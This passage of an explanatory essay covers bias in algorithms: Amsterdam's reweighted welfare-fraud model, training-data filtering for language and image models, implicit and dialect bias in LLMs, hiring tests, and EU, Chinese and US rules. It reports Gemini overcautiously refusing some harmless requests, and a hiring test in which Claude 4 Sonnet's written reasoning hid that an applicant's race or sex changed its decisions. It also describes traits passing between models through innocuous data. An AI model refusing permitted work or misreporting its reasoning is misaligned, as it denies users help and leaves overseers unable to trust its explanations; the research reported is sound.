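The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it tried *reweighting*, which makes some training examples count for more and others for less. The city sorted its past cases by whether the person had a Western nationality and whether the case had been worth investigating. It gave more weight to Western people whose cases had been worth investigating and to non-Western people whose cases had not, and less weight to everyone else.

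Here is how the method might work on 2,000 invented cases, with weights chosen to make the two groups' totals equal.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, worth investigating | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |

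Before reweighting, 60% of the non-Western cases were positive, compared with 40% of the Western ones, so a model could improve its forecasts by using any feature linked to nationality. After reweighting, half of each group counts as positive, and a feature's link to nationality no longer improves the forecasts. Suppose that people with several past addresses are more often migrants. If the number of addresses predicted positive cases only because of that link, its curve in the new model will flatten. If it also predicts positive cases among people of the same nationality, much of the curve will remain. The city needs to know people's nationality to set the weights, but the finished model doesn't use it as an input.

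This procedure does not show whether the original 60% and 40% were accurate. If caseworkers had judged migrants too harshly, reweighting would undo some of the damage. If the difference was real, the new model would understate the risk among migrants and overstate it in the other group.

Reweighting worked as the team had intended on the applications the city had set aside for testing, which dated from April 2021 to March 2022. The original model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, but the new model's false positive shares were nearly equal. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. The city reported in its national Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

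But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The original model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city didn't notice because it had not included parenthood in its bias tests.

### Whether fixing one gap must widen another

Reweighting also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the false discovery rate. Lighthouse argues that this is inevitable because reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". But the theorems behind the COMPAS dispute rule out only perfect equality, and a more accurate model can still narrow every gap at once. The table compares the original Smart Check with an invented, more accurate model for groups with the same base rates.

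| | Gap in the original model | Invented model, non-Dutch | Invented model, Dutch | Gap in the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 points | 45.0% | 35.0% | 10.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 22.3% | 14.5% | 7.8 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 20.0% | 22.0% | 2.0 points |

All three gaps shrink. Whether anyone could have built such a model from Amsterdam's 15 features is another matter.

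Lighthouse's claim is closer to the truth if the model gets no more accurate and only flags different people. In Amsterdam, flags against Dutch applicants were already wrong more often than flags against non-Dutch applicants. Replacing the weakest flags against non-Dutch applicants with weak flags against Dutch applicants would bring the false positive rates closer together but push the false discovery rates further apart. In a city where one group was worse off on both measures, dropping the weakest flags against that group could narrow both gaps.

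### The pilot

Amsterdam then tried the reweighted model on real welfare applicants. Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, says it started in April. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, according to Çapkurt. Before any home visit, a member of staff went through a checklist of six questions and decided whether the flagged case should go to an investigator. Applicants could refuse to let the model process their data, but nobody did.

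The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Smart Check was meant to reduce the number of investigations, but Lighthouse found that it increased them and barely changed the chance that an investigation would find something.

The city's evaluation was more favorable. The city concluded that Smart Check selected applications more effectively than the manual process, but called the bias analysis inconclusive. Openresearch.amsterdam also reports that false positives fell. Because the model had replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, nobody could compare the two on the same applications, so neither side's conclusion about effectiveness is secure.

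### Why the correction failed on new applicants

The cut-off probably explains why the model flagged so many people. The city built the model on data in which more than half the cases were positive, so its scores were likely to be too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose that 70 in every 1,000 new applications were worth investigating, and that the model made mistakes at the rates in the table for Dutch applicants. It would rightly flag 31 people and wrongly flag 240, or about 270 in all. The pilot flagged 258 per 1,000. The close match is partly luck, since the reweighted model had different error rates and 70 in 1,000 is only the rate at which caseworkers used to flag applications. Still, a cut-off that looks reasonable when half the cases are positive can give investigators too many cases when few are. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

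The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Lower base rates alone would, if anything, have preserved the bias against non-Dutch applicants. Even if the false positive shares were equal in the old data, non-Dutch applicants would still have had the higher false positive rate. If the model had kept those rates among new applicants, most of whom had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants would again have been worse off.

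The new applicants may have differed from the old ones in other ways. The city had tested its correction on applications that were one to two years old, and the link between previous benefits and nationality, for example, could have changed since. The correction could also have fitted chance patterns in the old data that did not recur. These explanations might account for the nationality gap, but they are less convincing for the gap between men and women, which also reversed although nobody had reweighted for sex.

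Chance could have produced much of the 22% gap in wrong flags between women and men. If half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, the gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about 13% of the time. The city's word "inconclusive" therefore seems fair, at least for sex.

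The labels may also explain the pilot's results. Staff decided whether each flag was correct, so a change in their judgement would look like a change in the model. If they were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, more flags against those applicants would count as correct, and the model would seem biased against the Dutch. The city had earlier found that caseworkers working without the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often, as the model did in the pilot. That could be a coincidence, or it could reflect how staff judged the cases both times. A better test would have had several people judge each application independently, without knowing the applicant's nationality or whether the model had flagged it.

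These explanations are compatible, and the published totals aren't enough to tell them apart. The pilot does show that a good result on old applications was not enough to justify using the model on new ones. Research for the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, summarised in its *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), likewise concludes that fairness measures alone can neither prove nor prevent discrimination, and that organisations need to keep monitoring their systems.

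### Whether the city should have stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. He said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that turned out to contain "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, though he accepted that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated.

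Çapkurt is vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, one of the bodies that had approved Smart Check, and she criticises the standard the city applied. The alderman stopped the project because he could not exclude bias "with certainty". She argues that nobody ever can, and that the question should be how much bias is acceptable and how to reduce the worst of it. She is right about this pilot, which was so small that demanding certainty from it in effect meant rejecting the model in advance. On the assumptions above, measuring the gap between men and women to within about 10% would take about 11,000 applications, seven times as many as the pilot had. Even de Koning's extra year would have supplied only about half of them at the pilot's pace.

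From late 2021, Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, about the model. The council objected to the use of year of birth, among other variables, and the city removed it. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the whole experiment. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, told journalists that "everyone was against it". The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. The 3% excludes honest mistakes, which the city also wanted to catch, but most of the people scored would still have done nothing wrong.

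Officials could easily have underestimated this opposition. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between slow decisions by humans and faster AI decisions that included more wrongful refusals. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of the AI than other people. The others overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

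Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought that adjustments could not make the project fair. Before the pilot, he warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model biased against migrant women, and that correcting for that could leave it biased against migrant women in certain postcodes. He was right that a correction for one group doesn't protect every smaller group within it, and the case of the parents had already shown that it can harm people nobody was checking. If 1,582 applications were too few to settle the question of bias even between women and men, these smaller groups would soon be too small to test. De Zwart also objected more fundamentally to judging people by the past behaviour of others, which a better model would still do.

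Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the objection applies to caseworkers too, since ending the pilot was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which had biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had never tried to correct systematically. One answer is that a city should have to show that an untested model works before using it on people who can't afford a delayed payment. This is a reason to test the model without consequences for applicants, as the city had done before the pilot, and to run it alongside caseworkers for long enough to compare them, but it doesn't show that the caseworkers are fairer.

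Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, regretted the spending, which the city put at roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. A colleague had suggested using the money for staff who could talk to welfare recipients in person. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Anyone wrongly flagged by such a system would get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation. Amsterdam has gone back to its caseworkers. It promised a report on their biases, but by June 2025 had postponed publication several times.

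## Language models and the filtering of biased text

Amsterdam's analysts had only 3,400 past cases to reweight, whereas the language models behind chatbots learn from hundreds of millions of web pages, far more than anyone could check by hand. Developers therefore use automatic filters to remove hateful and obscene text. These filters catch much open abuse, but they have also removed harmless writing by and about minorities, and they can do little about stereotypes spread thinly across millions of unobjectionable pages.

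### How web pages become a model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust the program until it can predict the next word in a vast collection of text. If the text mentions male engineers more often than female ones, the model will tend to do the same. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing a passage. This stage usually includes human feedback, the method Christiano helped to invent. A second program, called a *reward model*, learns to predict people's ratings of the language model's answers, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model rates highly.

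Most filtering happens before pretraining. The crudest filter is a word list, which removes any page that contains a listed word. A second kind uses the page's address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that blocks 4.6 million web domains and scores other addresses by the suspicious words in them. A third kind is a *classifier*, a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a page or picture is to be objectionable. The developer must then choose a cut-off, as the bank did for its loans. A stricter cut-off removes more of the harmful material but also more that is harmless.

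### Whose English a word list removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what a word list had removed from C4, a dataset used to train several early language models. C4 came from an April 2019 copy of much of the public web. Its makers filtered it with a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. This filter removed about 30 million of the 395 million documents that had passed the other filters.

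To see whose writing had gone, the researchers used a program that guesses which variety of English a text is in.

| Variety of English | Share removed by the word list | Share of the finished dataset |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The program was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some web pages, but only a very large error could explain a gap of 42% to 6%. A word list can't take account of who is speaking or why, and this one includes slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed and use among themselves.

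Only 31% of the documents in a large sample of those the list removed were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics, including debates about same-sex marriage. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample and found that 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list therefore removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives, although most of these pages were offensive or sexual.

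Dodge and colleagues recommend against word lists, but abandoning this one would have done little to make African American English common in C4. About 256,000 documents in the dialect remained, or 0.07% of the dataset. If the list had removed 42% of the documents in the dialect, there were about 440,000 before, which is still only 0.11% of the larger dataset. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites similar figures for other major datasets, from 0.007% to 0.18%. A developer who wanted a model to handle the dialect well would have to look for more text in it or give the existing text more weight in training.

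### An image filter that removed women

In 2022 OpenAI described a similar problem with DALL·E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The company had used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data. It set the cut-offs to catch nearly everything objectionable, which removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless.

OpenAI compared two versions of an earlier image model, one trained on all the data and one on the filtered data. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, which helped to explain the difference. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filtering classifiers might also be biased against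 pictures of women.

OpenAI corrected this by reweighting the filtered dataset, using another classifier trained to guess whether an image came from the full dataset or the filtered one. If the classifier gave an image an 80% chance of coming from the full dataset and a 20% chance of coming from the filtered one, filtering had made images like it scarcer, so OpenAI gave it a weight of 80/20, or 4. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values.

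Amsterdam used its weights to change the balance in its original records, whereas OpenAI used weights only to restore the balance that its filter had upset. A model trained on OpenAI's reweighted data would therefore still tend to draw more male chief executives than female ones. OpenAI acknowledged this and called bias in the original data a separate, harder problem.

### Google's overcorrection

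Developers can also correct a model's output without changing the pretraining data. Later in 2022, OpenAI added a step to DALL·E 2 for requests that described a person, such as "firefighter", without specifying race or sex. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

Google tried something similar with its Gemini app and went too far. In February 2024, the company switched off the app's feature for drawing people, three weeks after launching it. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke" because Gemini drew historical figures as members of the wrong race. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), by a Google senior vice president, explains that the company had tuned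 the app to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The app had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

Google's aim was reasonable, because someone who asks for a picture of football players has not specified their race, and a model should not always draw white ones. But a request for a picture of a medieval king of England is different, and Google's correction did not distinguish well enough between the two. Raghavan blamed the tuning of the app, so cleaner training data would not have helped.

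### Stereotypes in acceptable text

Dodge and colleagues also examined the text that remained in C4 after filtering. In paragraphs that mentioned Jewish people, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned Arabs. A model pretrained on C4 showed the same bias when it had to choose between ethnicities in questions such as who was a bad driver. This is what one would expect if the text had caused the model's bias, but it doesn't prove that it did.

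No filter that judges pages one at a time can remove a bias like this, because most of the pages have nothing wrong with them. A news report about a bombing in Iraq is not prejudiced, but a dataset with thousands of such reports and few about Iraqi weddings will associate Arabs with violence. Choosing different sources may help, since the gap was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles and absent in articles from Al Jazeera. But choosing newspapers to even out one comparison may skew another, and Dodge and colleagues doubted that developers could control many biases at once in this way.

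Fine-tuning can teach a model not to express such associations openly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with GPT-4, which looked nearly unbiased on standard tests. For example, when a question didn't give enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word test adapted from psychology, in which the model must write one of two group names beside each word in a list.

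An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the formula for scoring the answers:

bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

In one test, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were in science and mathematics. On a scale where 0 is no bias and 1 is a perfect stereotype, this result scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another test, GPT-4 paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1.

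On average, the eight models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. Most of these biases disadvantaged the expected groups, but the models associated gay people with positive words and showed no bias on Asian or Hispanic names. The larger models tended to be more biased.

A test like this can make a weak association look strong. The model has to put a name beside every word, so even a slight preference produces a score of 1 if it is consistent. The second part of the study therefore matters more. Bai and colleagues asked the models to make small decisions, such as whether Ben or Julia should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. The models again tended to follow the stereotypes, though less strongly than in the word test. An employer who uses a model to allocate work could repeat such choices thousands of times.

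### Prejudice against a dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found a larger difference between models' statements about a group and their judgments of its members. They paired each of 2,019 tweets in African American English with a translation into standard American English. Without mentioning race, they gave 12 models one version or the other and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. Unpaired tweets produced much the same results.

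The models linked the dialect with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the newest models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, responded only with favourable adjectives. The table shows the average favourability of the adjectives, on a scale from −2 to +2, for a model trained without human feedback and for its successor trained with it.

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
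|---|---|---|
| Race named | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Training on human feedback made the models much more polite about African Americans but had no clear effect on their prejudice against African American English. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because developers know about open racism, so they filter it out and train against it, but the usual human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and standard American English equally. Human feedback may even add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate on text closer to African American English, and often gave it lower scores.

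In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a defendant's tweet, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For murderers, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These figures show that the associations can affect a decision, but they don't estimate real harm, because no court decides cases this way. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

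These models are old, but newer ones have done no better on related tests. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used a word test on a street dialect spoken by young people of many backgrounds in the Netherlands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias score of 0.87 and GPT-5.1 had 0.80, where 1 is the maximum, while the smaller Qwen3-30B showed hardly any bias. Some of the measured bias came from models misunderstanding the words, but the pattern remained when the researchers counted only words that a model could explain correctly.

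Naming the dialect and the ethnic groups made the bias in the Dutch test worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found the same for African American English, contrary to earlier work. So it is no longer safe to assume that mentioning race makes a model less biased. The study also found larger gaps between the dialects when a model compared two texts directly than when it judged each alone, which is a concern for employers who ask a model to choose between candidates. Fine-tuning models to score the two dialects alike showed some promise.

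### Hiring tests, where the gap often runs the other way

In many hiring tests, recent models favour Black applicants and women. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of invented applicants for real American jobs. The applicants in each of the 24,024 pairs differed only in name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. The model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

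GPT-3.5, released in 2023, answered yes for job applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black-sounding names, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points found in a large experiment with human employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

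An average gap can understate how often the name changes a model's answer. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. It chose the Black-sounding name in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and the white-sounding name in roughly 1,460. A regulator who looked only at the gap would miss most of the cases in which a name changed the outcome. Some of these changes, however, may reflect the particular names used and have little to do with race.

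A model that passes a simple test for bias can fail a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that telling a model not to discriminate nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps in interview rates in a plain test. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black applicants and women. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points.

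The gap persisted after the researchers removed the talk of diversity from Meta's description, which had seemed the most likely cause. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not expose the bias. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the applicant's apparent race or sex changed the decision on 63 résumés, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An employer who checked those explanations for discrimination would find no sign of it. Gao and colleagues used a short, plain prompt, so the lack of bias they found in GPT-5.4-mini may not hold under a real company's instructions.

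The group that models favour also depends on the setting. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on invented résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names but listed languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering. The models could work out an applicant's ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. Chinese and Caucasian men did best, while Malay and Indian women tended to do worst. When the models compared résumés two at a time, the best and worst groups' success rates differed by 6.5 points on average.

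Some of these details might matter to an employer. A robotics club, for instance, suggests technical interests. But when a smaller test of four models varied only the stated language, the models still chose the Chinese version most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language. These results may differ from the American ones because developers have trained their models hardest against the prejudices that Americans test for. If so, the models have learned to treat particular groups better rather than to ignore race.

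### Editing the model instead of the data

Karvonen and Marks also tried removing information about race and sex from the model's internal workings. A model represents the text of a résumé internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about white people, did the same for texts about Black people, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction along which the numbers shift as the person's apparent race changes.

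Suppose texts about Black applicants average 2 along this direction and texts about white applicants average 6. The edit sets every applicant's value to the midpoint, 4, throughout the model and leaves the other information unchanged. The rest of the model should then receive much the same information about two applicants who differ only in apparent race.

In the open models the researchers tested, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below 1. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. The edit makes it harder for the model to use such proxies, which remain in a résumé after names are deleted. It lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge exam by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

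An employer that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't do this, because it can't access the model's internal numbers. The developers could, but the method has so far dealt only with Black and white applicants and with men and women. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) also give a reason for caution in *Aligned but Blind*, arguing that training models to behave well can increase implicit bias by making them less aware of race. Both findings could be right, because a model that doesn't recognise a stereotype as racial is unlikely to avoid it, while a hiring model that can't detect an applicant's race is unlikely to favour applicants by race. Anyone who edits a model should therefore test it on the task it will perform.

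### Traits that pass through harmless data

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, which can pass on traits that inspecting the text would not reveal. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any list that was not purely numerical and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A harmful trait also passed through number lists, even after they had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

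The effect depends on the two models starting with identical internal settings. Such models respond to training in similar ways, so training one to imitate the other's output, on any subject, makes it more like the other in general. In experiments with unrelated models, the preference generally did not pass from one to the other. Text written by people should not carry traits in this way either.

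Cloud and colleagues did not test racial bias, so it is only a guess that a prejudice could spread between models as a preference for owls did in their experiments. But if a developer uses a biased model to write training data for its successor, which is often closely related to it, checking the data for offensive content may not be enough. The developer may also have to test the model that wrote the data.

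### What China and the United States count as bias

China regulates training data directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health, including when they select training data. Technical requirements issued in 2024 added numerical thresholds, and a national standard based on those requirements took effect in November 2025.

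Under China's 2024 requirements, a provider must not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Staff must also check at least 4,000 random items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. If the provider uses software to check the data, it must sample at least 10% of the items, and at least 98% must pass. An item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Nine of these are kinds of discrimination. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, so the inspection screens out political dissent as well as racist abuse.

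A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate the share of bad items to within about 0.6 percentage points, however big the dataset. But 4% of a dataset the size of C4 is still 14.6 million documents. More importantly, the thresholds measure only how much bad text remains, not how much good text was removed, so a provider could delete every page in a minority dialect and pass more easily than before. The inspection would also miss an unbalanced collection of acceptable items, because each photograph of a male chief executive is acceptable on its own. The Chinese rules also require tests of the finished model's answers, which could catch open prejudice, but Bai and colleagues' results suggest that a model can give unbiased answers to direct questions and still follow stereotypes in its decisions.

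In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that targets efforts to correct bias in the language models federal agencies buy. It requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma they must not promote. It cites a model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. The order sets no thresholds for training data. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model.

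The order's neutrality rule is mainly about judgements that developers build in on purpose. The dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found came from ordinary text, and probably no developer intended it, so the rule would be hard to apply to it. The order's list of concerns includes discrimination by race or sex, but it also includes models incorporating the idea of "unconscious bias". A developer that fine-tuned its model to treat two dialects equally might wonder whether an agency would see the change as removing a bias or adding one.

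The hiring results are a problem for both governments. A model that favors Black applicants by 9 points discriminates by race, whatever the reason, and the Chinese measures prohibit discrimination in either direction. But a check of the training data would probably not find the cause, and a vendor could still truthfully disclose that it had instructed the model not to discriminate. Finding the gap requires testing the model on pairs of applicants who differ only in race, with the instructions a real employer would use.

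## The EU AI Act's rules on training data

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers far more of what a developer does with data than China's rules do, from the choice of records to the correction of bias. Unlike China's rules, it sets no numerical limit on the share of bad items in training data. Its main provision on data, Article 10, applies to high-risk systems, including those used for credit, hiring and public benefits. It would therefore cover a bank's mortgage model, one of the two examples Vestager gave. No bank has to comply yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, postponed the duties by 16 months in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026.

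Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. An organisation that uses a system in its work is a *deployer*. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both. An employer that buys hiring software is normally only a deployer, so the supplier is responsible for the training data.

### What a bank would have to do

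Suppose a bank wants to train a model to decide on online loan applications from all over the country. Its training data would be files on 40,000 past loans, mostly from branches in well-off districts. The bank can't avoid Article 10 by arguing that its model is harmless, because systems that profile people don't qualify for that exemption. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the article's current text, which lists eight matters that a provider's handling of data must cover. The table shows how the bank might deal with them.

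| Matter listed in Article 10 | What the bank might do and record |
|---|---|
| Design choices | Explain why the model predicts default within two years instead of loan officers' decisions |
| Collection and origin of the data | List the branches and years the files came from, and why customers originally gave the information |
| Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Describe who entered each default and by what rule |
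| Assumptions about what the data measure | State that a recorded default should mean a failure to repay, and check whether it does |
| Availability, quantity and suitability | Count the files from each group and district |
| Possible biases | Compare recorded defaults and the model's errors between groups |
| Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | Count every missed payment from its due date, whoever the customer was |
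| Gaps in the data and how to address them | Note that nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, and lend to a few of them to find out |

Much of this is paperwork, but it can help analysts find faults in the data. If collections staff recorded one group's missed payments more readily than other people's, ordinary testing would not reveal it. An analyst who has to write down who entered each default, and by what rule, has a fair chance of finding out.

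The data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and the bank must remove mistakes and fill gaps as far as it can. It must judge all this by the model's purpose. Files that would do for lending in a rich suburb may not do for a whole country, where some applicants have seasonal farm incomes. It can combine several datasets to meet the requirement, for instance by adding repayment records from a lender in poorer districts. The same criteria apply to the records the model learns from, those the bank uses to tune it and those it keeps for the final test. (If an AI system doesn't learn from data, only its test data must meet them.)

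The Act does not define "sufficiently". Suppose 1,200 of the 40,000 past borrowers belong to an ethnic minority, and the bank keeps a fifth of its files for the final test. The test then includes about 240 minority borrowers, of whom perhaps 216 repaid. If the model wrongly flags 15% of those 216, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%. To estimate the rate to within two percentage points, the bank would need about 1,360 minority borrowers in the test alone, which is more than it has in all its files. It could look for more data or argue that 240 people are enough, and Article 10 does not settle which is right.

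The bank must draw up technical documentation before it uses the model, and keep it up to date. Most providers must keep these documents for ten years, while banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The bank checks its own compliance, and nobody outside it has to approve the model first. Among the listed sensitive fields, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently need an outside assessor. A regulator may see the bank's evidence only if it asks.

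### Testing for ethnic bias without ethnic data

The bank must look for ethnic bias, but it has probably never recorded anyone's ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids organisations to process *special categories* of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless one of a few exceptions applies. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so the bank can test for bias on them under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Amsterdam, for example, reweighted its welfare data by nationality. But nationality is a poor substitute for ethnicity, because a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco would count as Dutch.

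The original AI Act contained an exception for this purpose. Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to meet six conditions, which the new Article 4a keeps:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, such as replacing names with codes.
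- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when their retention period ends if that comes sooner.
- The provider records why it needed these data and why others would not do.

The bank might write to past borrowers, ask their ethnicity, store the answers under code numbers, compare the model's errors between groups and then keep only the totals. But the Act doesn't require anyone to answer. If only half of the 240 minority borrowers in the test reply, the margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to nearly 7, and the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

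The ban on sharing makes outside checks harder, because the bank could not send the records to a university. It could run outsiders' tests itself, as Amsterdam did for journalists, but the outsiders would have to trust the bank. Deletion can also make it harder to tell whether a correction has lasted. Amsterdam's correction worked on old applications, but the bias reversed on new ones. If a bank deleted its ethnic data after a similar early success, it would have to collect more to notice the failure. The bank could reasonably argue that it has not corrected a bias until the result holds for new applicants, but it would still have to delete the data when the retention period ended.

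Even the people writing the technical standards have found these conditions hard to define. James Davenport, a mathematician, convenes the working group responsible for the standards on data and bias. In his 2025 talk *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, he asked for help with how to standardise "cannot be effectively fulfilled" and "strictly necessary".

### Who may use sensitive data since July 2026

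The original exception did not cover developers of systems outside the high-risk list, or deployers of any system. An employer that bought hiring software, for example, could not rely on the exception to check how the software treated the employer's applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to both groups and loosening the test of necessity. The Parliament and Council accepted the extension but not the looser test.

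| Who may process sensitive data to find and correct bias | Original Article 10(5) | Commission's proposal | Article 4a as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | If strictly necessary | If necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | No | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |
| Providers and deployers of other AI systems and models | No | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |

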